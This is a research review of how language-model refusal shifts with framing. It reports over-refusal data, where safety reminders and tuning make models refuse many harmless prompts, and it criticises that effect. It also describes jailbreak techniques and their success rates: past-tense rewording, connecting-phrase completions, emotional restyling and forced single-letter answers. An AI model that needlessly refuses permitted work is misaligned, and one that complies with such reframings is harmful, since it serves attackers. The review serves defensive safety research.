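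Even a "but" that introduces caution may not lead a model to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues show a sample from GPT-OSS-20B after removing an internal signal linked to refusal. Two sentences in its reasoning begin with "But" and raise a concern about the request, yet the model then complies in full. This is a single example from an altered model.

### A refusal signal that drops at the end

If most changes of stance have no effect, one might expect a model's internal signals to stay steady as well. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a large change in some models, but in an unexpected place. They trained a classifier to give a refusal score at every token,

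$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{\top} h_j + b)$$

where $h_j$ is the model's activity at token $j$, $W$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. In poorly aligned models, including two that had learned from R1, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at a height typical of well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the reply. Models that did better on safety tests showed little or no drop.

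These last tokens, the markers that close the reasoning, are the same for every prompt and contain no connective, so a model can go from apparent concern to compliance without a "but" at that point. The content of the reasoning still seems to matter, because the drop shrank and refusals became more common when the researchers cut the reasoning short. They also found attention heads that lower the refusal score at the closing markers. Silencing about 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

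Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse, which the model then suppresses. But their examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and their examples of non-refusal from ordinary chat, so the classifier may partly detect harm rather than an intention to refuse. On this reading, the model represents the request as harmful throughout its reasoning, but this doesn't lead to a refusal. Similarly, Kwon's small Qwen model complied after an agreeing opening even though its activity still represented the request as harmful. This reading would also reconcile the late drop with the early predictions by Ri and colleagues, who trained their classifier on the outcomes of both harmful and harmless prompts.

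### Adding reminders to the reasoning

Several defences insert text into a model's reasoning to make it reconsider. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) first sorted reasoning segments into questions about safety, refusals, harmful content and neutral text. The questions, such as "Wait, let me think again" followed by a query about safety policies, were common before safe replies and almost absent before unsafe ones. They were also the most likely segments to lead directly into a refusal.

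Their method, SafeRemind, inserts a question like this when the model is unusually sure of its next token. It measures certainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and a low value means that the model strongly favours a few tokens. The researchers chose these moments because the models' own safety questions tended to follow low entropy. On JailbreakBench, the share of replies that a judge model rated as safe rose from 53% to 90% in one model trained on R1's reasoning and from 67% to 98% in another.

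This effect is large, but "wait" may have contributed nothing to it, because the inserted text also asks outright whether the request is harmful. Ri and colleagues compared a SafeRemind phrase that begins with "Wait, let me think again" with another method, SafePath, which starts the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first". The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model complied with, then the share of harmless prompts it refused.

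| Model | No reminder | SafeRemind, with "Wait" | SafePath, without "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

The reminder without "wait" reduced harmful compliance more in three models and almost as much in the fourth. The two methods also differ in where and how often they insert the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. But it shows that a model can become more cautious without a contrast word, and that mentioning safety probably matters most.

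Both reminders also made every model refuse more harmless prompts. In Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind cut harmful compliance by 14 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 32 points. The harmless prompts came from sets designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so refusal rates in everyday use would be much lower. Still, a model that had reconsidered each request should have become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Olmo's reasoning also changed stance less often with SafeRemind, 0.30 times on average instead of 1.43, although the inserted phrase is an instruction to think again.

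Training has produced similar trade-offs. Training Qwen3-8B with ThinkSafe cut its compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which then refused 14.8% of harmless prompts instead of 44.9% but complied with 71.7% of harmful ones instead of 26.5%. Turning reasoning on also tended to make a model either comply more or refuse more on both kinds of prompt.

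Mou, Luo and colleagues, in *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, give some evidence that reasoning with explicit self-reflection can defend base models against jailbreaks while preserving the quality of their replies. Those models had no prior safety training, so they may have had less of a tendency to refuse, which would have left reflection less to strengthen.

Timing may matter more than the choice of word. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* reports that a brief reminder is needed only in the first few steps of reasoning. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found that the sentence right after a model restates the request can indicate whether the model will proceed safely. Both results fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that models decide early. But in *ReasoningGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much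 of the danger in the middle and later steps, so the best moment to intervene may vary with the model or the attack.

### Inserting or removing the word alone

No published experiment seems to insert or remove "wait", "but" or "however" by itself in a model's reasoning and then measure refusal. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. Whenever a model tried to stop reasoning, they blocked the closing marker and optionally added a word such as "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the reasoning had reached 10,000 tokens. The models gave safer replies than by default, but they were safest with no reasoning at all. The test doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the extra length.

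Ri and colleagues also forced models to reason past their usual stopping point, apparently without adding "Wait", and saw little change in refusals. The word could explain the difference between the two results, but so could any of the differences in the studies' models, prompts and judges.

A proper test could reuse the resampling method. Researchers would insert "Wait,", "But", "So" or "Also," at the same sentence boundary, with no mention of safety, and let the model complete the reasoning and the reply. They would do this after both a sentence that raises a concern and one that plans an answer. If contrast matters, "But" should make refusal less likely after the concern and more likely after the plan, while "Also," should do neither. If "Wait," made refusal more likely in both cases, and on harmless prompts too, the model would more likely have learned to treat the word as a cue for caution.

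## Training refusal on some framings and testing it on others

Refusal training can also teach a model to react to particular words, so that it refuses a harmful request only in familiar wordings. Developers can't train on every framing. Training on a few could lead to narrow repair, in which the model refuses only in those framings, or to broad repair, in which it refuses in other framings too. The evidence for narrow repair is much stronger.

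### Tuning a model on three endings

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test with connecting phrases. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 unfinished harmful requests, each ending in a comma, "for example" or "one way is" and paired with a refusal. The requests came from a different collection than the 210 test questions. A harmless example in the same format would pair "Teach someone how to descale a kettle, one way is" with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance". They call the goal "abrupt refusal" because they wanted the model to refuse at once, even where a refusal doesn't fit the grammar.

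They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. $r$ sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $r = 16$, the correction to one of Llama's square attention matrices has less than 1% as many adjustable numbers as the matrix itself. Training made three passes through the examples in batches of 16, for about 190 updates.

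The researchers then compared the tuned model with the original on all the phrases.

| Ending | Used in training? | Effect of the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "one way is" | Yes | Attack success fell clearly, and refusals came sooner |
| "for example" and the bare comma | Yes | Little change |
| "Step 1:" | No | Improvement |
| The other six phrases | No | Small changes, mostly for the worse |
| Question mark (a complete question) | No | Attack success fell more than for incomplete prompts |

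The tuning worked for only one of the three endings, even though it was trained on all of them. The evidence that it fails on untrained phrases is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Kim and colleagues describe most of those phrases as more dangerous after the tuning, but they also call the changes marginal and report only one tuned version of Llama. Some of the small changes could be due to chance.

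### Shortcut learning and other explanations

Kim and colleagues explain the results by shortcut learning, in which a model learns an easy surface cue instead of the intended lesson. "One way is" is distinctive enough to serve as a cue for refusing, while "For example" is a very weak one because it occurs in so much harmless text.

This could explain why the two trained phrases gave different results, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table well. "Step 1:" never appeared in the training data, so the model can't have learned it as a cue. Results also improved more on complete questions, which contained none of the three endings, than on the incomplete prompts. The model must have learned something about harmful requests that didn't depend on the endings.

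"One way is" and "Step 1:" were the two strongest phrases before the tuning, so they also had the most room to improve. If the tuning made the model slightly more cautious in general, the effect would be largest for these two. The complete questions are the remaining case, and they had less room to improve than most of the incomplete prompts.

The format of the training examples may explain those results. Each example had "Response:" between the unfinished request and the refusal, so the model was trained to refuse at the start of a new response, where a refusal is grammatical, and not directly after "one way is". If the tests used raw text, as the main experiment seems to have done, the model had to continue straight from the phrase without that marker. A complete question is closer to the training examples because a new response can follow it naturally.

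Kim and colleagues instead think that abrupt refusal fundamentally conflicts with the coherence a model learns in pretraining. But Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, using examples in which the refusal directly followed the unfinished answer. Repeating the tuning without "Response:" would help decide between these explanations.

Markers of this kind can strongly affect refusal. In *BioRefusalAudit*, a small weekend hackathon project, DeLeeuw (2026) gave 75 biology prompts to Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The model refused 65 of them with its chat template and none without it. At least 13 of those refusals were to harmless prompts, since 23 of the 75 prompts were harmless and the model refused all but 10.

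The training data were also narrow. They paired unfinished harmful requests with refusals and, as Kim and colleagues describe them, included no harmless requests with the same endings. Such requests would have taught the model to refuse because of the harm rather than the ending. The researchers also don't report how often the tuned models refused harmless requests, so the improvement on complete questions may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

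Training on "for example" made little difference to that phrase's effect, so unfamiliarity may not be the main reason the phrase works. A badly matched training format could also explain the result.

The tuning had a different effect on Qwen3-4B. It refused sooner, but harmful replies became more common and its text got worse. According to Kim and colleagues, Qwen often reinterprets a harmful request in a safe way without openly refusing, and the borrowed "I'm sorry" conflicted with this tendency. That is plausible, but fine-tuning that was too strong for a smaller model could also have damaged its text. Training Qwen on its own safe replies would better test whether there was such a conflict.

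### Requests in the past tense

A request's framing can change without a connective. "How do I descale a kettle?" and "How did people descale kettles?" contain none and differ mainly in tense. In 2024, this difference was enough to defeat refusal training in most leading models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested 100 harmful requests with up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each, and counted the attack on a request as successful if any rewording got a harmful reply. By this measure, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

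The 20 attempts account for part of the increase, though a single attempt already succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate also depends on the judge and was 65% under a stricter one. Future-tense requests were less effective against most models, with success rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Past-tense requests had a 78% success rate against o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, but its replies were often less specific and so less useful to an attacker.

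A past-tense question can be a real question about history, so a general historical answer shouldn't count as a failure to refuse. Changing the tense is therefore a less clean test than adding a connecting phrase, which leaves the request itself unchanged.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that past-tense requests fall outside the models' refusal training data. Other researchers had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. To explain the difference, Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but must represent past and present differently. If this is right, whether refusal training on one framing carries over to another should depend on how similarly the model represents them, not on how similar they look to a person. Connecting phrases might then behave more like tenses than like languages,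 since a model needs to distinguish "for example" from "but" to continue a text properly.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with "Sorry, I can't help with that", and tested it on the other 50. To limit unnecessary refusals, they mixed in ordinary conversations in different proportions. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, past-tense attack success fell from 74% to 0%. This is clear evidence that the training fixed the past-tense weakness, even for requests that were not in the training data. The researchers don't report results for the future tense, which would have been an easy way to test whether the fix extended to other framings.

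### Attention heads that respond to tense

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, searched four open models for the cause of the past-tense effect. For each model, they collected requests it refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and requests it refused in both. They traced which connections between components influenced the replies, and kept the attention heads that appeared only when the change of tense had led the model to answer.

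In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching these heads off lowered past-tense attack success from 42% to 29%. Switching off random heads changed it by only one or two points, so the chosen heads contribute to the effect, but most of it remained without them.

Some of the heads also carry information about tense. A simple classifier could use the activity of one head to tell past from present with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Park and colleagues call this head a tense detector, which is a rather strong name given that accuracy. They suggest that the heads mark a request as historical and that this keeps the model from refusing, even if it has recognised the harm.

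Their repair has two stages. They first learn a set of factors that rescale each head's output,

$$H'_j = H_j \odot s_j$$

where $H_j$ is the output of head $j$, $s_j$ holds one factor for each of its channels, and $\odot$ multiplies them one by one. They choose the factors that make refusals of past-tense requests most likely. They then fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the factors in place, and finally remove the factors. The idea is that the model has to learn a way of refusing that doesn't rely on the vulnerable heads.

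After this training, most of these heads no longer appeared among the components behind successful attacks, but the classifier could detect tense from some of them slightly better than before. Apparently, the model still distinguished past from present, but tense had less effect on whether it refused. A good fix for connecting phrases would also have to reduce their effect on refusal while preserving the model's ability to use them, because a model that ignored "for example" altogether would write worse.

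### The cost in harmless requests

Park and colleagues also tried the plain fine-tuning fix on their own models, so its drawbacks can be compared with those of ASGuard. The percentages in the training column below are the shares of refusals in the fine-tuning mixture.

| Model | Training | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 74% | 3% |
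| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% refusals | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% refusals | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% refusals | 0% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 42% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 51% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% refusals | 47% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% refusals | 0% | 98.5% |
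| Qwen2.5-7B | ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% |

Training can evidently repair refusal of harmful past-tense requests in all three models, but the amount needed varies. A training mixture with 5% refusals stopped the past-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo but hardly affected those on Qwen, where it also tripled refusals of harmless requests.

The harmless requests were again deliberately difficult, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested on a different set from the other two models, so only rows for the same model are comparable. Even so, ASGuard more than doubled unnecessary refusals in Llama and raised them more than fivefold in Qwen, so it is hard to agree with Park and colleagues that it minimises them. ASGuard does well on the combined score, but that score also rises when a model refuses toxic prompts more often, which can offset the increase in unnecessary refusals.

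The increase in refusals also makes broad repair hard to measure. Park and colleagues tested the Llama model they had repaired for tense on two unrelated jailbreaks, one that adds machine-generated strings to a request and one that rewrites it in formal logic. Attack success fell from 15% to 1% on the first and from 30% to 15% on the second. These drops do not establish broad repair, because a model that refuses two thirds of difficult harmless requests will resist many attacks whether or not it has learned anything about framing.

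One way to correct for this is to subtract the change on harmless requests from the change on harmful ones, with both in the same framing $f$:

$$G_f = \Delta R_f^{\text{harmful}} - \Delta R_f^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the increase in the refusal rate after training. A large $G_f$ for an untrained framing would be good evidence of broad repair, while a value near zero would suggest that the model had only become more likely to refuse in general. None of these studies reports enough data to calculate $G_f$. For instance, the harmless requests used with GPT-3.5 Turbo seem not to have been in the past tense, although harmless questions about history are the ones a model is most likely to refuse wrongly after such training.

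### Fearful, curious and compassionate requests

The tone of a request can change while its grammar and aim stay roughly the same. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests from three public test sets in eleven styles, including polite, angry, fearful and flattering, and tested 16 models. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, the attack success rate on one of the sets, HarmBench, rose from 7.0% to 64.5% for a small Llama model, from 9.0% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 14.0% to 28.5% for Grok 4.

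These increases probably overstate the effect of any one style. No individual style had a success rate above 14% on HarmBench, although the rates for the 16 models average 36%. The most likely explanation is that the rates for each model count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions worked, which gives the model eleven chances to fail instead of one. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate styles individually succeeded more often than the plain requests, which averaged about 10%. Angry, threatening and scolding requests succeeded less often than plain ones, so the tone itself seems to matter, and unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation.

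Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each request in a neutral style before the target model received it, rather than training any model to refuse styled requests. The target model therefore didn't have to generalize to unfamiliar styles. On HarmBench, attack success fell from 63.0% to 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 28.5% to 5.5% for Grok 4.

Panda and Rai take the drop as evidence that style causes the jailbreaks. But if the rewriting removed only the added style, attack success should return to its level for the original requests. On another set, JailbreakHub, it fell well below that level. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 49.4% for the original requests, 60.9% for the styled ones and 7.0% after neutralizing. The rewriting must have removed other things, perhaps including jailbreak text already in the originals. They also don't report how the rewriting affects harmless requests, where a fearful tone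 may mean someone needs help.

### Demanding a single letter

An instruction about the form of the answer can weaken refusal more reliably than tone does. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each model every question twice, once with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, and once as an open question. The models refused many of the open questions, Llama far more often than Qwen, but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. The models also chose the right letter about as often for questions they usually refused in open form as for questions they never refused.

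To find the cause, the researchers added the parts of the multiple-choice prompt one at a time. They used 154 questions that Llama refused in most open trials and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which was the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. With the question and its options alone, this probability was about 0.5. It stayed between 0.34 and 0.52 when they added a sentence saying the question was multiple choice. When they also told the model to reply with only a letter, it dropped to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results.

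The options therefore had little effect compared with the demand for a letter. Like an unfinished sentence, that demand makes a refusal a bad fit for what comes next. A refusal after "one way is" would be ungrammatical, while here it would disobey an explicit instruction, so "competing objectives" is a natural description of the effect.

In Llama, activity at the end of an open question that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with a direction associated with refusal. In the multiple-choice version, the similarity was about 0.035, close to that for harmless prompts. When Epifantsev and colleagues switched off ten attention heads that promote the answer letters, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. The letter heads seem to compete with refusal, but switching them off restored only a small part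 of the 0.5 probability seen without the instruction. In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back.

The researchers didn't train on these questions, so it isn't known whether training a model to refuse in one answer format would carry over to another. Their results show that a model can appear safe on open-ended questions but lose most of its refusals when one sentence about formatting is added. It would be sensible to test any fix for the effect of connecting phrases on different answer formats too.

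### Training a model to ignore the framing

The best evidence that refusal training can extend to new framings comes from methods that compare two versions of the same request. Consistency training teaches a model to reply to a reframed request as it already replies to the direct one. If the model refuses the direct request, that refusal becomes the training target for the version with a story, an opinion or other text added.

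In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, to treat two versions of a prompt alike. One method trained the models to produce the same words for both versions, and the other trained them to have similar internal activity. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less vulnerable to jailbreaks, but training on the words worked better. The activity method compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. This would limit its use with connecting phrases, because a prompt ending in "one way is" and one ending in a question mark share only the chat template's markers at the end.

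The study also gives some support to the idea that training on another model's replies harmed Qwen in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Irpan and colleagues trained models to resist a user's wrong opinions, using replies from an older OpenAI model gave worse results than using the models' own replies, except for a tie on one measure for the smallest model. This doesn't directly test the effect of clashing refusal styles, because the older model was also weaker and the task was answering factual questions.

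Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on a fixed set of replies still leads models to memorise surface forms, much as Kim and colleagues suspected of their own tuning. In their version, the model writes a new reply $y$ to the reframed request $\tilde{x}$ at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then rates each token of that reply as if it had received the direct request $x$:

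$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. A large positive $\delta_t$ means the reframing made a token much more likely than the direct request would have, and training makes such tokens less likely. If the model starts to comply with a reframed request that its copy would refuse, the first words of that answer get a high $\delta_t$.

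The training set contained only 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions. The table gives attack success on jailbreak versions of 100 other requests.

| Model | No extra training | Fixed replies | New replies at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% |

The training and test jailbreaks came from the same automated method, so these figures mostly show that the repair extends to new requests in kinds of framing already seen in training. Han and colleagues also trained a separate model to attack each defended one, which could find its own framings. Its attacks succeeded on an average of 97% of the test requests without the extra training, about 5% after training on fixed replies, and almost none after training on new ones. (The abstract implies 13% for fixed replies, but the per-model figures fit 5%.) The attacker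 was a small model with a limited number of attempts, so a stronger one might do better.

This result is the clearest sign that broad repair is possible, and it includes a version of Qwen3-4B, the model that got worse in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Their failure therefore seems to come more from how they trained the models than from a limit on what such models can learn. Nobody has applied consistency training to connecting phrases, though it would suit them well. Researchers could pair each complete question with a version ending in "one way is", train on a few such phrases, and test the model on "Step 1:" and "by using".

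How much the training harms a model's other abilities and behavior depends heavily on the method. Training gpt-oss-20b on fixed replies reduced its accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability and made it refuse considerably more harmless requests. Training it on new replies preserved much more of its ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, is probably the most capable model in any of these training experiments, so it is unknown how well such training generalizes in the leading models of late 2026.

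Consistency training also assumes that the framing shouldn't affect the reply. That is reasonable for "one way is", which adds nothing to a request, but less clearly so for a question about history or a scene in a film. In an example from Han and colleagues, the trained model refuses to write a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim, because it would refuse a direct request for a scam script. A scene that hints at the trick without giving usable wording might have been a better reply, but the training can't teach the model to write one because the only target is the model's refusal of the direct request.
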